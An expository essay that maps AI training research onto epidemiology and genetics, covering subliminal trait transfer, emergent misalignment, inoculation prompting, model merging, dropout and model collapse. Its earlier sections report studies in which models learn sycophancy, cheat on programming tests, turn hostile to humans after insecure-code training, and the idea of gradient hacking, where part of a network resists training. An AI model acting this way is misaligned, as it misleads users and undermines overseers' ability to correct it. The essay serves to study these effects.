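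Some of the other conditions for transfer have no obvious counterpart in a host. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students through adapters of different inner widths. Transfer was strongest at a middle width, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, named the wolf in 50% of answers with its usual system prompt and 13% without it. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all its weights, so calling it an artifact of adapters goes too far. Still, a researcher thinking only in terms of viruses would have had little reason to vary the adapter's width.

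Epidemiology is a better fit for another of Tang and colleagues' results. They paired copies of the same model saved at different stages of its original training, and found that some were good teachers but poor students. Their formula multiplied one number for the teacher by another for the student and corrected for how close the two stages were. For Pythia, it predicted 90–97% of the variation in pairs not used to fit it. Epidemiologists often model transmission the same way, as infectiousness times susceptibility. The formula is useful for forecasting but compatible with many mechanisms.

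### Ten generations

The strict definition of infection also requires students to pass the trait on. Vo and colleagues started with three Qwen teachers that had a preference for owls. They trained each new student, always a fresh copy of the same base model, on numbers generated by the previous model. The teachers mentioned owls in all of their answers about animals, the first generation of students in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

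After the large initial drop, the rate fell by about 10% of its value per generation. The trait is therefore heritable for a while, but it gets weaker on average with each copy, like the bias in *Thought Virus*. The chains also somewhat overstate how heritable the trait is, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for having most of their answers pass the filter. Two of the eight teachers they examined wrote so many words among the numbers that the filter removed about 98% of their output.

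When the researchers removed Qwen's usual standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the owl-loving direction. A virologist might call this a latent infection. Nief and colleagues' work suggests a more specific explanation. They found that the adapter has most of its effect at the word "Qwen" in those instructions, and that switching it off at that word alone nearly eliminated the effect.

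### Dose and threshold

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tested how much exposure a model needs to become sycophantic. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements and another to correct them. They then fine-tuned copies of the honest model on between 100 and 8,000 number lists generated by the sycophantic one. At about 250 lists, sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points to around 94%, and it changed much less after that. Scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities fell.

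The word "dose" suits this design, but the sharp threshold does not follow from the biology. In the simplest model of infectious dose, each of D particles has the same small, independent chance r of starting an infection, so the overall chance of infection is about 1 − e^(−rD). This curve rises fastest at the start and then levels off, with no threshold. Ordinary machine learning can easily explain a jump, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will switch suddenly when gradual training makes another answer more probable.

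The threshold needs confirmation because the study judged sycophancy with a small program that compares the meaning of sentences, and such programs can fail to distinguish agreement from disagreement when the wording is similar. Reasoning scores fell by about 25% in both poisoned and control student models, so training GPT-2 on numbers, rather than the hidden trait, caused much of the general damage.

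Real infections are also specific, so measles does not cause mumps. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits form clusters, and a student model may acquire a different trait from the same cluster as the teacher's. This is easier to explain if training shifts internal directions that several traits share.

### Contagion inside one model

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, raises a similar question. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Calling this "contagion" suggests that the bad behaviour starts in one area and spreads to nearby ones. The rival explanation is that insecure code and hostility depend partly on the same internal direction, so training that strengthens this direction for one behaviour also strengthens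 it for the other.

Tan and colleagues produced the effect with harmless training data about odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is hard to see how a taste in music would spread from one subject to another until it reached hostility. A general shift in the model's character seems more likely, though the experiment does not identify a direction. Tests during training could distinguish the two accounts. If the change spreads by contagion, behaviours close to the training examples should go wrong first. If the behaviours share a direction, they should change together, and removing that direction should reduce them all.

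### Asking for the behaviour to prevent it

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025, and Daniel Tan of one group suggested the name to the other.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths problems with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the models learned to use capitals but mostly answered in English afterwards. In one test with Qwen, 75% of answers were in English and in capitals, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks or odd tastes. The models still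 showed the narrow behaviour in their training data, including writing insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied four unwanted behaviours: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers in maths, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. In the programming case, every training example was a cheat that worked only for the test shown. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Presumably it learned how to write code and follow the format without learning to cheat by default. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse.

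Both October papers dealt only with fine-tuning on fixed examples. In November 2025, Anthropic described using the method in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. The models still learned to cheat on programming tasks, but an instruction permitting cheating made them less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

Preventative steering, from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), has the same aim but changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. To calculate what they call a persona vector, the researchers average that activity over answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average over answers that do not. They add the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning, so that the model is already pushed towards the trait, and stop adding it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) applies the same principle with a removable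 adapter.

### Less pressure to change

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This could follow from the usual training rule, in which the gradient on the score behind a behaviour's probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, for example, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the gradient shrinks to about a tenth of its size. The model then has less to learn, and part of what it does learn may depend on the instruction being present.

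One experiment directly supports the explanation that an inoculating instruction works through what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage but used the same instruction, the model spoke German as Bob.

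Two results do not fit the explanation well. The instruction "You hate owls" prevented a model from picking up a liking for owls through training on numbers, although it should make that liking more surprising. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mainly makes the word "owl" more prominent, which an instruction to love or hate owls would account for. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen base model, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. However, an instruction can raise the probability of cheating without producing a cheat in a limited number of trials, so measuring that probability directly would be a better test.

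### What vaccination would predict

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognize a pathogen without causing the disease. If inoculation prompting closely resembled vaccination, it should share several other properties with vaccines.

| Prediction from vaccination | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Found | "You love birds" did not stop the transfer of a liking for owls, but instructions that named owls did |
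| Dose dependence | Found, with exceptions | Instructions that elicited more of the behaviour before training usually protected better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90) |
| Lasting memory | Untested | The experiments did not expose an inoculated model to the same data again without the instruction |
| Waning | Untested | Protection seemed weaker after longer training, but this was during the exposure rather than after it |
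| A cost | Found | Some models became more willing to misbehave on request, and the behaviour could return unexpectedly |

The reduced-pressure explanation also predicts the properties that researchers have found, so they do little to support the vaccine comparison. Under that explanation, an instruction has to describe the behaviour to make it less surprising, and a stronger instruction should do this better. Small changes of wording also matter more than either account would suggest. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

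Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour when something in the context resembles the training instruction, a drawback unlike a vaccine's side effects. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" brought back some emergent misalignment in a model inoculated against it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instructions contained an invented word for quarantine, and instructions that negated the original could still bring out the bad behaviour. If a model has learned to associate a behaviour with an instruction, a similar instruction might well bring it back.

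A vaccine is also given before infection, whereas the inoculation prompt is present during the exposure. A mask would be a closer comparison, since it reduces what gets through while someone wears it and leaves no immunity afterward.

Testing for lasting protection could distinguish the vaccination explanation from the reduced-pressure one. Researchers could fine-tune one model on harmful examples with the instruction and a matched model on harmless ones, then train both on new harmful examples without any instruction. If inoculation works like vaccination, the inoculated model should acquire the behaviour more slowly. Under the reduced-pressure explanation, there is no reason to expect protection, and the inoculated model might even learn faster, because it has already practised the behaviour.

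## Genetic recombination and the merging of models

Subliminal learning passes a trait between models through training data, whereas merging combines their weights directly. People who merge models often call the operation crossover, the usual computing term for recombination. According to *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), about 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for open language models are merged.

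### Recombination and blending

Most cells in an animal carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. The copies have the same genes in the same order but may carry different versions of them. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the copies line up, break at matching points and exchange segments. If one copy has versions A, B and C of three genes and the other has a, b and c, an egg might receive A, b and c. The combination is new, but each gene in it is a whole copy of an existing version.

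Mutation, in contrast, makes a new version of a gene. Gene transfer between unrelated organisms can add a gene that has no matching copy in the recipient, as when a bacterium picks up a small ring of DNA from a distant species and gains resistance to an antibiotic.

Recombination also differs from blending, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Many people believed this in Darwin's time, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute any useful new variation before selection could spread it. If X and Y are the values of some trait in two unrelated parents, and the trait has variance V in the population, the variance among their offspring is

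Var((X + Y)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2

If offspring inherited a blend of their parents' traits, half of the variation would disappear in each generation, and less than 0.1% would be left after ten. Recombination passes on whole genes, so the variation remains available.

Much of what researchers call crossover in language models is blending. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, treat the weights of adapters as genes and compute a child as

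child = t·(parent 1) + (1 − t)·(parent 2)

where t is larger when parent 1 has the better score. If the parents have the values 0 and 1 at some position, recombination would give the child one or the other, but this formula gives it something in between. A popular alternative called SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and it blends them too.

The meaning of "genome" also varies. For Minut and colleagues, the genotype is a short list of mixing coefficients, such as each parent's share. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, use a "genome" of 14 such numbers. Their crossover mixes two of these genomes, each a recipe for combining the same pair of models.

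### An objection from evolutionary biology

Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, compares gradient hacking with meiotic drive. Gradient hacking is a mostly theoretical problem in which part of a network influences training so that training does not change that part. Meiotic drive is a known phenomenon in which a gene gets into more than the usual half of the eggs or sperm. For example, two neighbouring genes may make a poison that kills nearby sperm and an antidote that protects the sperm carrying the pair.

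Recombination can separate the poison gene from the antidote gene, and a sperm cell left with only the poison gene dies. In mice, one cluster of these genes persists because a reversed stretch of chromosome prevents recombination inside it. Elmore sees recombination as a kind of government for genes. A gene whose partners keep changing cannot depend on them to help it spread at the organism's expense, so in the long run it does best by helping to build a healthy organism.

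A reader asked what in AI would correspond to recombination. A reply under Elmore's post said that probably nothing does at present, because recombination needs matching copies of each chromosome in the organism and in the wider population, and a neural network's parameters have no such copies.

The objection is right about ordinary training, which adjusts a single set of weights. But if ten people fine-tune the same base model, they get ten models with the same arrangement of weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a weight at a given position still has much the same function in all ten. This answers the part of the objection about the population, but not the part about the organism, since each model has only one copy of each weight and nothing recombines until someone merges two models.

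Merging also probably would not control a cheating circuit in the way Elmore describes. Averaging a model that has a poison-antidote pair with one that does not would weaken both the poison and the antidote but remove neither, and a single merge does not give a circuit new partners generation after generation.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

Networks that start from different random weights may have no corresponding positions, even if they behave identically. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with output weights 1 and −1, so that

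f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

For x = 3 this is 3 − 0, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3. Network B has the same two units and output weights in the opposite order, so it also computes x.

Averaging A and B position by position gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. The first unit has input weight 1 in A and −1 in B, which average to 0, and the same happens at every other position. Exchanging whole units fails too. A child with unit 1 from A and unit 2 from B has two copies of ReLU(x) and computes 2ReLU(x), while the opposite choice gives two copies of ReLU(−x). Swapping B's units first makes B identical to A, and both methods then work.

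| Network | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 | −3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 from A, unit 2 from B | 6 | 0 |
| Unit 1 from B, unit 2 from A | 0 | −6 |
| Average, or exchange of units, after reordering B | 3 | −3 |

The same example shows how researchers measure compatibility. Suppose a merged network takes a share λ of its weights from B and the rest from A. Every weight in B is the negative of the weight at the same position in A, so the mixture has A's weights multiplied by 1 − 2λ, and it computes (1 − 2λ)²x. If the loss is the average squared error and x² averages 1, then

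L(λ) = (1 − (1 − 2λ)²)²

On the straight line between the two networks, the loss is 0 at either end and 1 in the middle. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two networks, so it is 1 here and 0 after reordering. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is about zero.

### Matching units by ancestry or by function

Researchers in neuroevolution, who breed networks with genetic algorithms, encountered this difficulty long before anyone merged language models, and call it the competing conventions problem. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes how one phenotype has many genotypes, and how crossover between them produces dysfunctional offspring.

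The d units in a layer can be arranged in d! equivalent orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Two training runs that found the same solution would almost certainly store its units in different orders.

In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen dealt with the problem by recording ancestry. Their program, NEAT, evolves a network's connections as well as its weights. When a mutation adds a connection, NEAT gives it a number, called a historical marking, which every descendant of that connection keeps. When two networks mate, NEAT lines up the connections that have the same number. In its basic form, the child takes each of these from one parent or the other at random. The child also inherits connections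 that only the fitter parent has. This is much closer to recombination than averaging is, because the child inherits whole connections, matched by descent.

Historical markings cannot help with networks that have no common ancestor. Ainsworth and colleagues instead offer three methods for matching units by what they do. The first runs the same data through both networks and pairs units that respond alike. The second compares the weights directly, which needs no data and usually takes seconds to a few minutes. Finding the best possible match this way is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, so the program improves the match one layer at a time until nothing changes. The third learns the order of the units by training, which gives the best results but takes a great deal of computation.

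Merging more than two independently trained networks is harder. *Git Re-Basin* includes a procedure that repeatedly reorders the units of one network to match the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this mean may not be a working network. In the small example, the mean of A and B has a weight of 0 everywhere, so every ordering of a third network fits it equally well. The 2025 paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

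Biology has no counterpart to reordering the neurons of an unrelated network so that it can be merged with another. Chromosomes pair up because their sequences are similar, normally as a result of common descent, and no animal can rearrange another species' genome to make a compatible mate.

### Siblings and strangers

The comparison with recombination predicts that merging will work between models trained from a common ancestor and fail between models trained independently. The same prediction follows from the fact that a network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing its output. This fact also implies that independently trained models should merge once their units are aligned.

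Results with siblings mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues made ten adapters for Google's small Gemma 2 model, each trained on a different kind of data. One weighted average of all ten beat the best single adapter on eight of twelve tests, though two of the twelve have identical figures for several methods, which looks like a copying error. Minut and colleagues merged models fine-tuned for Italian, English, German and Dutch, and the merged model beat each of the four in its own language, by up to 19% on a science test. When they merged an English mathematics model with a Japanese one, it solved Japanese maths problems 10–20% better than either parent.

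Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts fails if the networks are not aligned first. *MeGA* (Yun, 2024) trained pairs of image classifiers this way. The individual networks classified 72–81% of test images correctly, but their averages scored 0.010. That figure is probably a misprint for 0.10, the score expected from guessing among ten classes, and the averaged networks had stopped working.

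Alignment often repairs this. Ainsworth and colleagues independently trained two ResNets, a standard network design, on a set of small images and found no barrier between them after reordering the units of one. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed two solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, which shows that the method's success depends partly on the kind of solution ordinary training finds.

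One of their results does not fit the biological comparison. The barrier between two small, unrelated networks, measured after alignment, fell gradually as both trained on the same task. By contrast, living in the same habitat does not make unrelated species able to interbreed.

Yun also reports an apparent exception to the rule about unrelated models. A genetic algorithm merged the same pairs without aligning them, and its best offspring scored between 74% and 82%, slightly above both parents. However, these offspring may be near-copies of one parent rather than real mixtures. The algorithm begins with 20 candidates, each with a mixing ratio drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them is more than 95% one parent is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Such a near-copy would still work, and selection would favour it. In one case the best candidate in the first generation scored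 80.4%, between the two parents' scores of 79.3% and 80.9%, as a near-copy might. Comparing the final weights with each parent's would show whether the offspring are real mixtures.

Sibling models, which share a base, can also become incompatible. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, note that merging becomes impractical when fine-tuning has taken models far from their base, and that no standard measure of compatibility exists. Kim and colleagues also found pairs with the same base whose internals match poorly. A shared base is therefore only a rough guide to whether two models will merge.

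Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models which evolve together by merging will stay compatible, because a model that drifts away from the others will stop having viable offspring and die out. They also suggest that separate species of models could form. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers would need to fine-tune two populations from the same base, merging models every few rounds in one population and never in the other, and measure the barrier between random pairs as the rounds go on. Both populations would need to move equally far from the base, since smaller changes alone would also keep models compatible.

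Some ways of combining networks don't require their positions to correspond. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, train a small "stitching" layer that translates the internal activity of one network into that of another. They tested it on medical images from separate institutions. Both networks stay whole, so stitching is more like a graft than recombination.

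### Does crossover add anything?

A merged model can do well because its parents had useful skills, because a search tried many mixtures and kept the best, or because exchanging parts between parents itself helps. Only the last explanation would support the comparison with recombination. Ablations, which remove one part of a method and measure how much performance drops, can help separate these explanations.

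Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct ablation. Removing crossover from their full method lowered scores by 2–5% on three tests, and removing mutation lowered them by 3–7%. Replacing score-based selection with random selection lowered them by 12–18%. Crossover had the smallest average effect of the six operations they tested. But the starting population already consists of random mixtures of the ten adapters, so the version "without crossover" still contains merged models. The ablation therefore shows that repeated crossover adds little after an initial round of mixing, but it is weaker evidence about mixing in general.

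Abrantes and colleagues' method, M2N2, comes closer to real recombination. It picks a random split point in the list of weights and a mixing ratio. With a ratio of 0.9, the child's weights come mostly from one parent before the split and mostly from the other after it. M2N2 also makes models compete for credit on each test question and pairs models with complementary strengths. The researchers used it to merge a mathematics model with one trained to shop on a simulated website, both built on Meta's Llama 2.

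| Model | Maths score | Shopping score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without the split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Search for one mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The child model kept nearly all of the shopping skill but lost almost half of the mathematical skill. Storing both parents and sending each task to the right one would give an average of about 82. Among the merges, the split point made a difference of 2.3 points. Each average comes from only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.3 for the two versions, so the difference could be due to chance.

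The much larger gap between M2N2 and the layer-by-layer search cannot be attributed to recombination, because the two methods differ in several ways. In another experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators. M2N2 scored 84.85 on matching pictures to captions, only slightly more than the 84.67 scored by a merge from a search for mixing ratios.

They also evolved small digit classifiers from random weights. The genetic algorithm did better at first with crossover than without it, but later got stuck at a worse solution, which the researchers attribute to a loss of diversity. The variance calculation shows that blending would reduce diversity, although selection does too. Repeating the experiment with whole units exchanged instead of averaged would show how much blending contributed to the worse solution.

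The *Darwin Family* results are even less favourable to crossover. Kim and colleagues at the company VIDRAFT report that a merge of two Qwen models scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. The better parent scored 86.2%, and a simple average of the parents scored 86.1%. The merge's lead over the better parent is equivalent to between one and two questions.

Their method also uses a diagnostic that estimates which parts of each parent matter for reasoning. With the diagnostic switched off, so that only the evolved recipe set the mixture, the score fell to 84.4%, below both parents and the simple average. This test may underestimate evolution, because the researchers kept the rest of the recipe fixed, and a search that had never used the diagnostic might have found a better one. Even so, these results give no evidence that evolving the recipe by itself beats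 averaging.

The clearest support for crossover comes from NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen tested on balancing two poles on a moving cart. The full program needed about 3,600 attempts on average, compared with about 5,600 for a version without crossover. This was a small problem, and NEAT used historical markings to keep the genes matched.

In 1995 Terry Jones proposed a control for crossover called the headless chicken test. It replaces the second parent with a random individual and changes nothing else. If the offspring do just as well, crossover was only acting as a large mutation. For merged language models, an experimenter could shuffle the second parent's changes to the base model within each layer, which keeps their size but destroys what they encode.

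Biology also suggests that genes that work together should do better when offspring inherit them together. A test of this in M2N2 could take the same proportion of weights from each parent but choose them at random instead of dividing them at a split point. If the random version did as well, keeping neighbouring weights together would not explain the benefit.

### The Royal Road

Genetic algorithms already had a famous failure of this kind. John Holland, who developed them, believed that crossover works by combining building blocks, short pieces that are good in themselves. In the early 1990s he, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a problem called the Royal Road, in which this should be easy. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 ones and zeros, divided into eight blocks of eight. It scores points for each block that is all ones and nothing for any other block.

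On this problem, the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to find the full solution, while a simple hill climber needed about 6,200. The hill climber flips one digit at random and keeps the change unless the score falls. Crossover should have worked very well here, since it can combine blocks found in different strings.

The idea itself was sound in principle. A random string has any given block right with probability 1/256. If a program could save every correct block the moment it appeared and combine them all without loss, it would need about

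256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 696

evaluations, roughly nine times fewer than the hill climber. The real algorithm fell short mainly because of hitchhiking, a term from population genetics. When one string found a block early, its copies took over the population and carried their wrong digits in other blocks along with them. Correct versions of those blocks then disappeared before crossover could use them.

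The biological idea led to a definite prediction, which failed, and more detailed biology helped explain why. Researchers who merge language models have rarely tested a biological idea this thoroughly. They usually report that the merged model outperforms its parents, but many kinds of search would produce that result.

### Dropout and the theory of sex

Dropout shows how a biological idea can lead to a successful method without explaining why the method works. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them. After training, all the units are active. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the method fully in 2014. As a motivation, they cited a theory by Adi Livnat and colleagues that sexual reproduction favours genes which work well with many different partners, because recombination keeps breaking up fixed combinations. Units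 under dropout also have to work with changing partners.

Dropout reduced errors on images, speech and text. But there is an explanation that does not mention sex. Take a single input x with weight w and target y, and keep the input with probability p. The average squared error over the random choices is

(y − pwx)² + p(1 − p)w²x²

The first part is the ordinary error of the average output. The second part is a penalty that grows with the square of the weight. Penalties on large weights were a standard way to reduce overfitting long before dropout.

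The penalty also discourages dependence on a single input. Suppose that two inputs both equal 1, the target is 1 and p is 0.5. A network could put a weight of 2 on one input and 0 on the other, or a weight of 1 on each. Both give the right answer on average, but the penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training favors spreading the weight across both inputs. The formula is no longer exact in larger networks with ReLU units, but training should still favor spreading the weight.

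Dropout's success is therefore good evidence that dropout works, but almost no evidence for the theory of sex, in animals or in networks. Hinton has also said that the idea came to him at his bank, where the tellers kept changing, presumably because fraud would require them to cooperate. Dropout would work equally well whether or not either story of how he arrived at it is true.

Dropout comes closer than merging to the function that Elmore assigns to recombination, because a unit's partners change at every training step. It does not recombine anything, though, since there is only one parent and no exchange. It is unknown whether dropout would break up a circuit that resists training, and it might instead favour circuits with spare copies.

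## Genetic drift, inbreeding and ancestry among models

A model can influence later models through the text it writes, even if nobody merges it with another model. If that text becomes training data, words can disappear from the data purely by chance, as versions of genes do in a small population. In the simplest case, the same equation describes both processes.

### Words lost by chance

Suppose a model stores only the frequency of each word. It generates a text of n words, drawing each one independently according to those frequencies. A second model takes its frequencies from this text and generates n words of its own, and so on.

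Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that this is exactly the Wright-Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed around 1930. Each word corresponds to an allele (one version of a gene), and the text to a population. The drift is called neutral because no word has an advantage. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual frequency changes at random, and a word that falls to zero cannot return.

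Let H be the diversity of a text, defined as the chance that two positions picked at random hold different words. The two picks in the next text land on the same position with probability 1/n, and then the words match. Otherwise the model drew the two words independently from the old frequencies, so they differ with probability H. The expected diversity of the next text is therefore

H′ = (1 − 1/n)H

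After t generations, a share (1 − 1/n)ᵗ of the original diversity remains on average. After 100 generations, this share is 37% if n = 100 and 90% if n = 1,000. Eventually a single word fills the whole text. Geneticists call this fixation, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls it total collapse. A word that starts in k of the n positions has a k/n chance of reaching fixation.

For a text of four million words, the formula gives a loss of only 0.0003% of diversity in 12 generations. But H depends mostly on common words, and rare words are lost much more easily. A word that occurs once has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance of being absent from the next text, which is about 37% however long the text is. The branching calculation for outbreaks that die out also applies here. It gives an 86% chance that the word has disappeared by generation 12, compared with about 23% for a word that starts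 with ten copies.

Riis ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle (about four million words), Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations in which each text completely replaced the last, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary remained, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. Only about 17–21% of three-word sequences remained, because a sequence can disappear even if all its words survive. The exact equation assumes independent draws, which this model does not make. Sorting the surviving words by their original frequency would show how closely the equation still applies.

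Drift removes rare words regardless of whether they are mistakes or worth keeping. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, both the spellings and Austen's rarer vocabulary declined over the generations.

The theory fits less well when different replacement rates are compared. Riis's formula makes the random variation proportional to α(2 − α), where α is the share of the text, chosen at random, that is replaced in each generation. Replacing half the text should therefore cause three-quarters as much drift as replacing all of it. With Doyle, however, replacing half lost 16% of the vocabulary in 12 generations, and replacing all of it lost 53%. This may be because the program kept the same original passages each time, so the words in them could never disappear.

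### Fresh text as migration

In population genetics, a few immigrants per generation can keep a small island population from losing its variety. Fresh human text has the same effect in the word model. Suppose that a share m of each new training text comes from people and the rest from the previous model. Two words in it both come from the model with probability (1 − m)². If at least one is fresh, they differ on average with the original probability H₀, because drift does not change expected frequencies. So

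H′ = (1 − 1/n)[(1 − m)²H + (1 − (1 − m)²)H₀]

Diversity now settles at a steady level instead of falling to zero. When m is small, that level is about

H/H₀ = 2nm/(1 + 2nm)

The product nm is the number of fresh words per generation. One fresh word keeps about 67% of the diversity and ten keep about 95%, whether the text has a thousand words or a million. These numbers are surprisingly small, though the fresh words protect common words much better than rare ones.

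Keeping all the old text also preserves most of the diversity. If each generation adds n words to a growing collection and the next model learns from all of it, the batch added after the first t makes up 1/(t + 1) of the collection. Its random errors multiply diversity by 1 − 1/(n(t + 1)²). These losses shrink so quickly that their total is finite, about 0.64/n. With n = 100, more than 99% of the diversity remains forever, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each generation's text replaces the last.

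*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training more generally, as repeated estimation from samples whose size can change. In the word model, the fraction of diversity that survives is the product of (1 − 1/n) over all generations, where n is the number of words in each generation's text. If the first text has 100 words and each later text is twice as long as the one before, about 98% of the diversity survives indefinitely, even without fresh text.

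### Experiments on model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then repeatedly trained a new model on the output of the previous one. The models first stopped producing unlikely kinds of text, and later their output became narrower overall. Keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

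Sina Alemohammad and colleagues called a similar problem in image generators "model autophagy disorder", or MAD, a reference to mad cow disease. They found that quality or diversity fell over the generations unless each generation received enough fresh real data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that errors did not grow without limit when new data was added to the old instead of replacing it.

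All three results agree with the drift calculations. Population genetics deserves some credit for working out the effects of sampling, migration and fixation decades earlier. The mechanism is arguably the same too, since in both cases variety disappears because a finite number of copies is a random sample of what came before. But a statistician could have derived the same equations without mentioning genes, so the experiments do not favour a genetic account over a statistical one.

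Drift cannot explain every collapse. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. They used four image collections: cartoon characters, handwriting, butterflies and faces. Each round fine-tuned the same pretrained model afresh on the previous round's pictures. Quality usually began to fall in the third round, and the pictures became unrecognisable two or three rounds later.

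Even with 90% real images in every round, the standard measure of error doubled over six rounds. This suggests that sampling error was not the main cause, because that many real images should then have prevented nearly all of the damage. Accumulating all the earlier images did not prevent the collapse either, nor did generating more images for each description.

The guidance scale, which controls how strictly a picture follows its written description, had the largest effect of any setting. At 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and patterns repeated. At 1.0, the pictures blurred until no structure was left. A value of 2.5 worked best for cartoons and handwriting, and 1.5 for photographs.

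### Losses in a consistent direction

Yoon and colleagues explain this with another part of genetics, the theory of quantitative traits such as height. They compare the guidance setting to a breeder who discards individuals at one or both ends of the range. If a trait follows a bell curve, discarding the lowest 10% raises the average by about 0.2 standard deviations. If new variation restores the spread after each round, the average rises by about 1.2 standard deviations in six rounds.

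Their theorem has the same form, with an average that moves steadily and a variance that stabilizes. They call the movement "mean drift", but a geneticist would call it a response to selection, because genetic drift has no preferred direction. The model matches the measured amount of fine detail in the pictures quite well, but it has two adjustable numbers, the shares discarded from each end, so the match may be partly due to fitting those numbers to the data.

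Language models have a comparable setting called temperature. A temperature T below 1 makes likely words even more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose that two words have frequencies of 60% and 40%, every model samples at T = 0.8, and the texts are so long that sampling error is zero. The more common word reaches 78% after five generations and 98% after ten, whereas drift alone would leave both frequencies unchanged.

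*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It separates four sources of error in image generators that mix fresh and synthetic data. One of these, truncation, is enough by itself to move the model further and further from the real data.

Real networks also make approximation errors, because they cannot represent every pattern in their data. A network usually gives some small probability to a word it has never seen in a given position, so a lost usage can come back. This resembles mutation more than anything in the neutral model. Riis accepts that large language models do not literally behave like word-counting models, and claims only that drift and selection affect both.

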